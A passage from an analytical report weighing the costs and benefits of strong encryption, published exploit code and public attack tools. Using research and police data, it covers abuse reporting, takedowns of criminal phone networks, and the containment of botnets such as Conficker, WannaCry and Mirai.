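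NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. More than half of the drop occurred because Meta had started to bundle reports about the same viral image. The 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents, still about 7 million below the 2023 total. Yiota Souras, NCMEC's chief legal officer, told Congress in *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (2025) that Facebook had sent 6.9 million fewer reports even after adjusting for bundling, and that encryption was the most probable cause. Souras also said that NCMEC supports end-to-end encryption to protect privacy, but objects to its use by default on social media without safeguards for children.

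In a letter to the Senate, Meta (2026) replied that bundling had "contributed significantly" to the decline. That is true of the raw total, but NCMEC had already removed the effect of bundling from the 6.9 million. A better reason for caution is that Google, X, Discord and Microsoft also each reported at least 20 percent less in 2024, and NCMEC couldn't explain why.

Reports also fell earlier, when a December 2020 change in EU privacy rules stopped platforms from voluntarily scanning private messages. Reports about EU countries dropped by about 58 percent and stayed down until lawmakers passed a temporary exemption, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Abuse surely did not halve in that time. The number of reports depends on how hard companies look and what they can see, so the drop after Messenger's encryption is good evidence that companies detected less abuse,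 but it doesn't show whether the amount of abuse changed.

The later figures are just as hard to interpret. Reports of adults enticing children online rose by 158 percent in 2025, to 1.4 million, partly because a 2024 law required companies to report them, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The total for the year was 21.3 million reports. About 1.1 million of these came from Amazon's AI division, which later found that 99.6 percent of its reports were false alarms, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

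A lost report also does not always mean a lost chance to rescue a child, because many of the files are copies. In 2025 only 48 percent of the images and 28 percent of the videos that companies sent to NCMEC were unique. According to an internal Meta forecast, which IBTimes UK quoted from unsealed court documents, encryption would have left the company unable to volunteer data to police in 600 child exploitation cases and 1,454 cases of sextortion, or blackmail with sexual images. These numbers are far smaller than 6.9 million, but they refer to cases that police could have investigated.

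Meta has tried to make up for the loss by monitoring how people behave, such as whether teenagers keep blocking an adult. In 2025 it flagged more than 265 million Facebook accounts as potentially suspicious and took steps to keep them away from teenagers. Such a large number must include many harmless people, and flagging accounts doesn't prove that abuse fell. Meta still sent nearly 11 million reports that year, so it could still detect many suspected cases.

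### How police got inside criminal phone networks

Police did much better against criminals who bought special phones. EncroChat sold encrypted handsets for about €1,000, plus €1,500 for each six months of service, and promised anonymity and remote deletion. The French gendarmerie began investigating in 2017 after repeatedly finding the phones on gang members. The company ran its service from servers in France, where investigators installed a device that got around the encryption. By 2023 police had analyzed 115 million conversations among an estimated 60,000 users, arrested 6,558 people, and seized or frozen nearly €900 million along with 103.5 tonnes of cocaine, according to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023).

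Belgian investigators and their partners did the same to a rival network, Sky ECC, in 2021. In Belgium alone, courts have convicted more than 1,200 people and investigators have identified nearly 5,000 potential suspects, according to Belga News Agency's *Already more than 1,200 people convicted in Sky ECC cases*. The messages also helped solve 15 murders in Albania. They were still leading to cases in June 2026, when Europol described an investigation of 42 suspects in a Kosovo drug network, according to The Brussels Times' *Encrypted messages expose Kosovo crime network behind €80m drug empire*.

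In the third large operation, the police supplied the phones. When they shut down a network called Phantom Secure in 2018, more than 14,000 of its devices in Australia became useless. The FBI secretly ran a replacement, called ANOM, and let trusted criminals recommend it to others, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Operation Ironside*. By August 2021, police had arrested 993 people worldwide. They have charged 392 people in Australia, where defendants failed in a final attempt to keep the intercepted messages out of court, Bolza reports in *Bad news for alleged criminals nabbed in AN0M app sting*. Police in South Australia then arrested another 55 people, according to TechNadu's *55 New Arrests Made in Operation Ironside in AN0M App Sting*.

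These operations required court orders, control of servers, treaties for sharing evidence, and the power to arrest people. They succeeded because each network had a seller, a server or a reputation that the police could take over, so the police never had to break the encryption itself. This was not community defense, because the millions of honest people who encrypted their own messages and the programmers who maintain encryption software contributed nothing to it.

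Police would find these operations harder to repeat against criminals who use ordinary apps. These criminals had paid thousands of euros for a conspicuous product when free apps offered strong encryption. A dealer who uses Signal, along with tens of millions of other people, has no crooked supplier for the police to infiltrate, though officers can still hack an individual phone or recruit an informant. The arrests and seizures are impressive, but they don't establish that the drug trade shrank, and customers of one broken network repeatedly moved to the next.

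### The demand for a way in

Because infiltration is slow and reaches only some criminals, many police chiefs and ministers want companies to keep a way to read messages for lawful searches. The standard reply comes from *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), in which fifteen cryptographers and security researchers, including Harold Abelson and Ross Anderson, argued that police access would force companies to abandon good practices, such as deleting each key after use so that a later theft can't expose old messages. It would also add complexity, and therefore new flaws, to systems that engineers already struggle to secure. The stored keys would attract spies and thieves, and a company that opened its messages to one government would have trouble refusing others.

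American law requires phone companies to build in a way for police to listen. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA disclosed that the Salt Typhoon hackers had copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders. Phone networks differ from encrypted messaging apps, so the parallel is inexact, but the episode undercuts the assumption that only authorized people will use access built for police.

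Some governments prefer to have the phone check images before it encrypts them. This avoids a store of keys, but if people send 10 billion images a day and the scanner wrongly flags one in a million, it will produce 10,000 false accusations every day. Critics add that a government could order the same scanner to look for political material.

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain rather than comply. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October the Financial Times reported a new order covering only British users. Ordinary British customers had lost a protection that any determined criminal could replace with other software. The export rules of the 1990s had a similar effect.

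The European Commission proposed in 2022 to let authorities require messaging services to search private messages, including encrypted ones, for child abuse. Member states dropped compulsory scanning from their common position in November 2025. According to NCMEC, the exemption that allowed voluntary scanning then expired on April 3, 2026. This latest European setback for detection came from privacy law rather than encryption, because platforms in the EU lost the legal basis for searching even messages they could read.

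American politicians got some results with less drastic measures. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into how poorly Meta, Amazon, TikTok and five other companies reported child exploitation. By August, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, NCMEC had told him that all eight had made substantive improvements. Better reports help police use whatever companies can still see, without requiring anyone to weaken encryption.

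### A harm that societies tolerated

Governments tolerated the misuse of encryption more than they contained it. They broke up several criminal networks, but police can read a smaller share of what they intercept than they could in 2015, and no group of private defenders has reversed that. Governments largely accepted this loss because weakening encryption would have exposed far more people than it would have helped.

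Strong encryption in ordinary apps helped some criminals more than others. It probably changed little for drug gangs, which had the money and motive to obtain encryption whatever Meta or Apple did. It made more difference to careless offenders, who would never have installed PGP but whose messages are now encrypted by default. Default encryption also protects honest users, most of whom are just as unlikely to install it themselves. Leaving strong encryption legal but off by default would therefore help police catch more abusers, but it would also leave more ordinary people open to thieves, stalkers and foreign spies.

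Strong encryption very likely protected more people than it helped criminals. Nobody has measured the crimes it prevented or enabled, so this judgment rests on the enormous number of people who use it and on what happened when protection was weak or absent. The judgment is also about totals, and the harm is less evenly spread than the benefit. Nearly everyone with a phone benefits, while much of the harm falls on abused children, who had no say in the matter.

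## Does publishing attack code help defenders or attackers?

People who find a flaw in a program often write a short exploit, called a proof of concept, to show that the flaw is real, and many post it online. Others release offensive security tools, which are reusable programs for breaking into computers and controlling them afterward. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks with these tools and report the weak spots, but criminals and spies download the same tools. Because security companies log both attacks and repairs, published attack code provides the most direct test outside AI of the pro-proliferation argument.

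Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, described the dispute over publishing attack tools in *VB2020* (2020). Critics object that free tools help attackers, who no longer have to build their own. Supporters reply that the tools teach defenders, keep penetration testers up to date and bring new people into a field short of trained staff. *Offensive Security Tooling is Great, Here is a Defender Telling You Why*, a talk at the HITB security conference, argues that mature detection teams also benefit from the research behind the tools.

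Proofs of concept have supporters for similar reasons. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that defenders can use one to check whether a reported flaw exists and whether a patch fixes it. Some researchers also publish to pressure a software maker that doubts or ignores a flaw. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and holds back the details until a patch is ready. Much of the argument about exploits is therefore over whether to publish them before the patch, with it or later.

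### When the exploit comes before the patch

Kenna Security sells software that tells companies which flaws to fix first. It commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a data-science firm, to analyze its customers' records alongside attack data from other sources. The analysts had evidence of real attacks on 473 of the more than 18,000 flaws from 2019. Their report, *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020), follows those 473 flaws until mid-2020.

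For three quarters of these flaws, fewer than one organization in 11,000 detected an attack. Organizations typically fixed half of their vulnerable machines within about a month of the patch, while attackers took about two and a half months to reach half of their eventual targets. Repairs then slowed and attackers caught up. Over about 15 months, attackers had the advantage for 9 months, or 12 when someone had published exploit code before the patch. In those cases, attacks also came 47 days earlier on average.

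The analysts offered three possible explanations. Early exploits might push owners to repair their systems sooner. They might help security companies write signatures, the patterns security software uses to recognize an attack, so that defenders notice the same attacks earlier. Or they might help attackers.

*Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) tested all three on almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, using repair records from nearly 500 organizations with 13 million machines and other devices. When exploit code preceded the patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average than when the patch came first, and owners took an average of 63 days to repair, up from 53. Signatures also arrived later, perhaps because a surprise release disrupts coordination among the people who find flaws, the makers and security companies.

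The analysts also looked for attacks that had gone unnoticed until a signature revealed them. For 17 percent of flaws, the first recorded attack fell on the day the signature went live, but less than 0.2 percent of all recorded attack activity fell on that day. They concluded that publishing exploits before patches helps attackers more than defenders, and suggested that publishing them at all might do the same. Among flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without it, and were attacked at six times as many organizations.

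### How much of the difference did publication cause?

Serious flaws attract both criminals and researchers who write exploits, so attacks and published exploits would tend to appear together even if publication had no effect. Kenna and Cyentia similarly suggested in Volume 6 that exploits and patches cluster in time because everyone realizes at once that a flaw matters.

Volume 7 has only one real control for this problem. When the analysts compared only flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely, the gap in attack activity grew from 15-fold to nearly 30-fold. That rules out the simplest version of the objection, but such flaws still differ in how easy they are to exploit and how much an attacker can gain. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* reported that detected attacks jumped fivefold once exploit code came out. This comparison is more useful because a flaw's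 severity doesn't change on the day someone publishes an exploit. However, news coverage and new signatures often arrive at about the same time, so they could explain some of the jump.

Another problem is that both volumes count the days to an attack from the release of the patch. Suppose attackers first exploit two flaws 100 days after disclosure, and researchers publish an exploit for each on day 10. One maker released its patch on day 0 and the other on day 60. Only the second flaw counts as a case where the exploit came first, and its attacks appear to come 60 days sooner, although attackers took equally long after disclosure to exploit both. Some of the 98 days may therefore reflect makers' delays in releasing patches. The repair figures have a related weakness, because they count from the flaw's publication and so can include days before a patch existed. This could account for the 10-day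 delay, and it could also hide a benefit from publishing exploits early.

The attack figures also count attempts, many of which fail. Network sensors register an attack even if the target doesn't run the vulnerable software, and they can't always distinguish criminals from penetration testers, who both use popular public exploits. If security companies write better signatures for flaws with public exploits, the sensors will also catch a larger share of the attacks on those flaws than of the attacks on others.

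Finally, Kenna has a commercial interest in the subject. Cisco's sales brochure *How Kenna Security Works* advertises the product with the series' finding that attackers are seven times more likely to use a flaw when exploit code exists. Kenna benefits if customers treat exploit code as a warning sign, but whether it would benefit if researchers stopped publishing the code is less clear.

Academic research supports part of Kenna's conclusion. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared attacks on flaws disclosed to everyone at once with attacks on flaws disclosed through a limited channel. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. According to a Temple University summary, however, the total volume of attacks didn't change. Attackers used the flaw more intensively at first and then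 dropped it sooner.

Publishing an exploit before the patch probably helps attackers, since studies with different weaknesses have all found that attacks come sooner. The evidence that it increases attacks overall is weaker, and neither 98 days nor 15-fold is a reliable estimate of the damage.

### Who picks up the tools

A proof of concept is often hard to use. When Dang and colleagues asked eight security experts to reproduce 150 flaws from public reports, the experts managed only 28 percent directly, mostly because the reports were incomplete or the vulnerable software was hard to set up. Combining several sources and using AI to fill in the gaps raised the success rate to 79 percent. Offensive security tools spare attackers much of this trouble, so these tools should matter more to people with little skill.

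Litvak studied who uses open-source attack tools. As he explained in *The OST map*, he and his colleagues compiled leading tools in many configurations, recorded the resulting code patterns and searched for them in a database of millions of malware samples. They added other tools from published reports on attacks. *malware gangs love open source* (2020), a repost of ZDNet's article about the work, gives a total of 129 tools, while The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) lists 80 projects and 29 script-based tools.

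The map linked the tools to attackers ranging from ransomware gangs to government agencies. The least skilled copied code they barely understood and often forgot to remove incriminating traces. More capable criminals adapted the code to fit their own programs, and the most skilled attackers, including some state-backed groups, built it into their private toolsets. Litvak told The Daily Swig that criminals had a strong motive to use free tools because they had smaller budgets than governments. Turla, a sophisticated hacking group, began its attacks with Metasploit, a free and widely used testing toolkit, so that a failed break-in would leave only traces that anyone might have left.

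Turla surely could have built its own tool, but it gained anonymity from using one that thousands of other people used. This weakens the argument that public tools make no difference because serious attackers could build their own. Criminals also seem to use such tools heavily. The security company Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 servers that controlled malware in 2020, and the most common software on them was Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, both made for security testing, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product, so charging for a tool didn't keep it away from criminals.

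But neither count measures how much harm publishing the tools added. Without them, some of these groups would have written, bought or stolen other tools, and nobody knows how many would have given up. The counts also leave out the break-ins that companies prevented because a penetration tester had used the same tools first.

Shared tools give defenders one measurable advantage, because attackers who reuse public code also reuse its recognizable patterns. Intezer used those patterns to find malware from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, that most security products had missed. Litvak still doubted that the most complete tools, which give an attacker nearly everything needed for a break-in, do more good than harm. He advised developers to make their tools harder for criminals to adopt and easier for defenders to detect, which would preserve much of the tools' value to penetration testers.

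### What secrecy would not have prevented

Attackers often find flaws before anyone publishes them, which critics of publication sometimes overlook. A flaw that attackers exploit before its disclosure is called a zero-day. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reports that in 2012 Bilge and Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 zero-days. The secret attacks had lasted 312 days on average, and the longest had lasted 30 months. Keeping quiet about these flaws would have protected only the attackers. Disclosure ended the small number of hidden attacks and gave owners a chance to protect themselves, but the volume of attacks then rose by as much as 100,000 times.

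Kenna and Cyentia's figures also show that attackers often exploit flaws without published code. The analysts found public exploits for 6.5 percent of the flaws in Volume 7, attacks on 3.7 percent, and both for only 1.3 percent. About two thirds of the attacked flaws had no known public exploit, and four fifths of the flaws with a public exploit had no recorded attacks. Withholding all exploit code would have left many of the attacked flaws just as exposed.

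In open-source software, a skilled attacker can work out what a flaw was by comparing the code before and after the patch. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with public patches and found that programmers had posted the fix before the official disclosure in 97 percent of cases, by a median of 18 days. The paper also presents an AI system that writes proof-of-concept exploits from patches, so holding back an exploit probably delays attackers less now than it did when Kenna collected its data.

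Published exploits can also help defenders directly. Shoaib, Suh and colleagues built a program that reads a public exploit and writes rules for detecting its use in a company's logs (*Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, 2026). They tested it on 45 flaws. Only 37 of these had a rule in any of the three main public collections, and for 33 of those, the exploit was published before the rule, by a median of 22 days. With the new program, defenders could have started looking for attacks during that gap.

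The program's rules detected attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws. For 31 of these, the rules only flagged requests to the vulnerable part of a website, which an analyst would then have to investigate. For the other 12, stricter rules found evidence of the exploit itself and raised no false alarms in 27,081 harmless requests. This is a benefit of publication that Kenna and Cyentia couldn't have observed, because defenders didn't have the program. But the 22-day gap also gave attackers a head start, and detecting an attack doesn't remove the flaw.

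### The race to install the patch

Several recent studies suggest that attackers have become much faster. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) puts the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation at about 550 days for flaws from 2019 to 2021, and at 3 to 11 days for those from 2024 to 2026. The real change is almost certainly smaller, because the data end on July 1, 2026. A flaw published that June could only show an interval of a month or less. The median for recent flaws will rise as attackers exploit more of them for the first time in later years.

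Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that many of the underlying dates are also unreliable. They collected open records on 3,758 exploited flaws and discovered that one source recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. These entries accounted for 40 percent of the attack dates in their first measurement. After they corrected the error, the number of flaws that attackers had apparently used before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. Anyone who used the uncorrected data to test whether publication leads to attacks would have counted some publications as attacks.

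The corrected records contain usable dates for both the patch and the first known attack in only 455 cases. The patch came first in 307 of these and the attack in 59, and the order was unclear in the rest. Where the attack came first, the patch followed after a median of 7.6 days. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, cites a similar median of nine days for flaws already under attack. Catalogs often list attacks late, so attackers must have used some of the 307 flaws before the patch. Still, much of the recorded exploitation seems to have hit victims who hadn't installed an available patch.

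How quickly owners install patches depends heavily on who made the software. In Volume 7, organizations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days for Linux and the business-software company SAP. The pace of attacks varied much less by maker. Repairs to Google and Microsoft products stayed ahead of attacks for the whole two-year period, while repairs to Siemens and WordPress products stayed ahead for only three months. Kenna and Cyentia attribute the faster patching to frequent automatic updates and well-organized disclosure programs. Automatic updates protect even owners who never read security bulletins.

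The comparison between makers doesn't control for how easily owners can update each product. A laptop can restart overnight, but a factory may have to stop production to update the Siemens equipment that runs it. Automatic updates help only where owners leave them on. Mozilla's Firefox browser updates itself by default, yet organizations took 187 days to fix half of their Mozilla flaws, perhaps because many companies prefer to test updates first.

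Delaying the publication of an exploit after a patch is released gives owners time to install the patch. In 2021 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began waiting an extra 30 days before it published full details, and Kenna and Cyentia urged other researchers to do the same. Organizations fixed about half of their Google and Microsoft flaws within 30 days, but took another four or five months to fix three quarters. The same wait would have protected far fewer machines from flaws in most other makers' products.

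## Who contained the outbreaks and crime services built on public malware?

When owners patch late and attackers get in, others have to limit the damage. Since 2008, volunteers, security firms, internet companies, courts and police have tried, with very uneven results. Many of the attackers they faced ran a botnet, a network of infected machines that one person controls remotely. Many also used code or exploits that other people had published, leaked or sold.

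### Conficker and the race for web addresses

On October 23, 2008, Microsoft released an emergency patch for a Windows flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Four weeks later somebody released Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself) that used the same flaw. On November 20 the research institute SRI saw about 3,000 infected computers an hour trying to break into its monitoring network. By nine the next morning it saw 115,000, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. Most later estimates put the number of infected computers above 5 million, and one security expert put the peak at 15 million. By another estimate, 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

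Every day, computers infected with the Conficker worm checked a new list of 250 web addresses for instructions. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, so they could register the addresses before its author did. The security firm FireEye had tried this against an earlier botnet, but it ran out of money after about two weeks and the criminals regained control. Against Conficker, Microsoft worked with the companies that run domains such as .com and .org, academics and the volunteer group Shadowserver as the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, waived its fees.

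The author responded with a version that chose from 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 national domains such as Belize's .bz. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the operators of those domains to help, and the vast majority did. When the new version began checking for instructions on April 1, 2009, the group had blocked every address.

This was a weakest-link defense, because the author needed only one free address. In March the group missed two or three, which helped the author move nearly a million computers to the new version. Those computers could also pass updates directly to each other, without a web address. A week after April 1 the author used this channel to install fake antivirus software on them, apparently for a paying criminal group.

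Volunteers and firms did almost all the work. By late March the mailing list had at least 300 members, many of whom worked unpaid at night and on weekends. One member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although it had funded SRI's research. Police from several countries followed the discussion, but nobody had caught the author by the time the history came out, despite a $250,000 reward from Microsoft. Even with so many members, the volunteers depended on ICANN and the domain operators, who controlled a chokepoint and could block addresses in bulk.

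Nearly all the members whom The Rendon Group interviewed thought they had prevented a major attack. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because Rendon's history rests largely on interviews with 15 participants, who also reviewed the draft. Rendon concedes that the malware's author didn't seem to have tried very hard. The publicity may also have scared the author off.

The clean-up failed. A year after the outbreak, between 5 and 13 million computers still carried the early versions, and members called it an "absolute failure". Some firms could earn money by cleaning up a particular network, but nobody had a business reason to clean up the whole internet. Many infected computers ran counterfeit copies of Windows, whose owners seldom install patches. The volunteers had to keep working, because the author might have regained control of millions of machines if they had stopped. Several members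 reported burnout, and the core group recommended that future efforts hire two or three people to manage the daily work.

### WannaCry's off switch

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a Windows exploit it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. On May 12 a worm called WannaCry used the exploit to spread ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. The worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the National Health Service trusts in England.

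Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic, noticed that WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address. He bought the address for about $11, as researchers often do to track an infection, and only later learned that WannaCry shut itself down whenever the address responded. The outbreak slowed drastically that day.

Few events fit the best-shot model as well as this one, in which one person protected a huge number of strangers, including computer owners who had ignored the patch for two months. But the defense worked because WannaCry's makers had left an off switch in their program, and the switch could not recover files that the worm had already encrypted. Other hackers soon tried to restart the outbreak by flooding the switch's web address with traffic, so Kryptos Logic had to keep it online. Microsoft helped by issuing free patches for old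 versions of Windows that it no longer supported. Police had no part in stopping the worm. In 2018 the United States charged a North Korean programmer but has never arrested him.

Six weeks after WannaCry, an attack called NotPetya used the same leaked exploit but had no comparable kill switch. The White House estimated that it caused more than $10 billion in damage. NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it spread from one vulnerable machine to patched computers on the same network.

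### Mirai and its descendants

Some of the botnets that attacked Hutchins's address used Mirai, a program that infects routers, security cameras and other cheap connected devices. Three young Americans had written it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which knock a website or network offline by flooding it with traffic from many machines. Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked Mirai for seven months and found that it peaked at 600,000 infections (*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, 2017). In September 2016 it hit a French hosting company and a security journalist's website with nearly 1 terabit per second of traffic, and in October it disrupted the internet for many people on the US East Coast, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*.

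The journalist, Brian Krebs, had been getting free protection from Akamai, an internet company that specializes in defending sites from attacks. Akamai dropped his blog because the attack, which came from a botnet of household gadgets, was costing too much. Google then took over under a free program for news publishers.

At the end of September one of Mirai's authors posted the source code online. Antonakakis and colleagues describe how other people quickly made their own versions, which competed for the same vulnerable devices. In November an attack with one of these versions cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. The company got most of them back online within days by sending an update to their routers. Few camera makers could send updates this way, and few camera owners had a reason to ask for one, since an infected camera still works while it attacks somebody else.

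The FBI found the three people who wrote Mirai, who pleaded guilty in 2017 and avoided prison by helping with other investigations. By then, arresting them could no longer contain the program. In late 2025 Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attacks, blocked an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, about 30 times larger than those of September 2016. It came from Aisuru and Kimwolf, two related botnets descended from Mirai. Cloudflare then counted more than 930 exceptionally powerful attacks in six months, according to Antipov (2026) in *Терабит в секунду — это уже норма*, an article for a Russian security site.

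Police in several countries acted against the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets in late March 2026. By June, StormWall was arguing that the operation had brought no improvement in Russia, according to CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026). StormWall sells DDoS protection and benefits when customers feel threatened, but other observers also saw attacks become more powerful. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, credited police with some effect on the number of attacks but reported that larger botnets and hijacked cloud servers had made attacks more intense.

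Attack totals are a poor guide. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million attacks on networks in the third quarter of 2026 (Divya, 2026, *Hackers Launch Over 18 Million DDoS Attacks in Three Months, Cloudflare Reports*). Its competitor Netscout recorded 9.1 million worldwide in the first half of the year (Gibson, 2026, *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks*). The periods differ, but a gap this large suggests that the companies see different traffic or count attacks differently.

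A few companies with enormous networks have contained much of the damage from Mirai's descendants by absorbing floods of traffic that would overwhelm almost any customer, but nobody has contained the infections. Since April 2024, Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords, the weakness that Mirai first exploited, on new connected devices. The ban doesn't fix devices that people already own.

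### Closing the attack-for-hire shops

People who can't build a botnet can buy DDoS attacks from websites known as booters, with prices starting at a few dollars a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. The attacks typically last 5 to 10 minutes. Police have tried to close booters for years, and researchers at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere have measured the results unusually well.

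*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared weekly attack counts with those expected from earlier trends and the time of year. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same method and four sets of attack records to study a larger campaign by the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) and the Dutch police.

| Event | Who acted | Fall in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted | Source |
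|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | Forum owner | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | Court | 24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | Police | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Mirai sentencing and other actions, October 2018 | Courts and police | 40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
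| Seizure of 15 booter sites, December 2018 | Police | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of 49 sites, December 2022 | Police, with firms and academics | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| Seizure of 13 sites, May 2023 | Police, with firms and academics | No clear effect | – | Vu and colleagues |

The longest-lasting effect followed a private forum owner's closure of the main place where sellers found customers. Payment companies also had some influence. When PayPal cut off booters, only 11 percent of the vDOS customers who had paid through it switched to Bitcoin, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

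Seized booters often came back quickly. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) reports that one booter seized in December 2018 was back among the world's million most visited sites within three days, under an address registered in advance. The seizures also did nothing about the badly configured servers that booters use to amplify their attacks. Fixing those servers is up to their many owners, who mostly don't suffer from the attacks.

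The 2022 campaign was more thorough. Academics monitored and ranked the active booters every week, American hosting and domain companies redirected the seized addresses to a police notice, and the NCA set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never returned. The rest came back, usually within a day, but had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. Even so, the number of attacks recovered in about six weeks, partly because new booters had opened. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

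Even the six-week fall may overstate the police's effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four data sets also showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the 2022 drop as an upper limit on the takedown's effect. They also found that forum users had become more afraid of arrest and less likely to think that booters were legal.

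The cheapest measure may have worked best. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people in Britain who looked for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. The growth in attacks on British targets almost stopped, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The American comparison makes this better evidence than a before-and-after count. But attacks on British targets rose sharply about two months after the advertisements ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

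Police have since combined both approaches. In April 2026 they took down 53 domains, arrested four people and obtained data on more than 3 million user accounts (Paganini, *Operation PowerOFF*, 2026). They also bought advertisements aimed at young people and had more than 100 web addresses removed from search results (The Brussels Times, *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust*, 2026). Given the earlier results, police will probably have to keep repeating these measures. The Cambridge researchers accept this in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, arguing that it would be a success if booters became a niche service for committed criminals instead of a casual tool for teenagers.

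### Why exploit kits declined

An exploit kit is a web service that infects visitors' computers through flaws in their browsers. In the early 2010s, these kits let criminals with little skill infect people who merely opened the wrong page. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) studies the exploit trade between 2010 and 2017 on a Russian-language forum where sellers offered several of the best-known kits. Allodi spent about six months gaining entry to the forum. Customers typically rented a kit for a week to a month.

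The security company Symantec had detected large-scale attacks using 84 percent of the exploits Allodi sampled from this market. But publishing an exploit could destroy its value to a seller. Administrators stopped one member from charging $3,000 for a Windows exploit because a proof of concept was already public.

Arrests disrupted the trade without ending it. In 2013 Russian police caught the creator of Blackhole, then the leading exploit kit, and rivals took its place. The forum began to vet new members after a prominent participant was arrested that year, but it later relaxed its rules, and Allodi found that prices and the numbers of participants and exploits on offer were all rising. Some of those exploits were sold separately or bundled with other malware, so the growth doesn't show that kits were infecting more people.

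In June 2016 Angler, another leading exploit kit, vanished after Russian police arrested about 50 members of a hacking gang. The security company Proofpoint found that exploit-kit traffic fell by more than 90 percent between January and September, and this time the surviving kits never regained their former importance. The arrests probably caused the sudden drop, but they can't easily explain why it lasted, since the arrest of Blackhole's creator had changed so little.

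A likely reason is that the kits were running out of targets. In 2015 Flash, Adobe's software for web video and games, accounted for eight of the ten flaws that kits used most, according to Recorded Future. By the end of 2016 Google's Chrome browser was updating automatically and blocking Flash on most sites by default. Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020 and disabled it in January 2021. A few software makers made these decisions for all their users. Many criminals turned to email attachments and stolen passwords, so total infections may have fallen much less than infections through browsers.

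### Unlicensed Cobalt Strike

Defenders had a legal advantage against Cobalt Strike, the security testing tool popular with criminals, because a company owns it. Fortra, which sells it, vets its customers, but criminals had been sharing unlicensed copies. In March 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an association through which health organizations share information about threats, won a US court order to cut off servers running those copies. They relied partly on copyright law.

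The NCA led a wider operation in June 2024, with police from several countries and data from private firms. Investigators flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers had taken 593 of them offline by the end of the week. In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorized copies in use had fallen by 80 percent in two years.

Firms, courts and police succeeded in reducing unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike, with little sign of help from volunteers. But the figure comes from the tool's owner, and it counts copies of one tool instead of break-ins. The legal strategy worked because the owner had never released Cobalt Strike widely. Some attackers had already moved to free alternatives such as Sliver, an open-source testing tool whose license lets anyone copy it, so its makers could not sue criminals for doing so.

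### Free keys for ransomware victims

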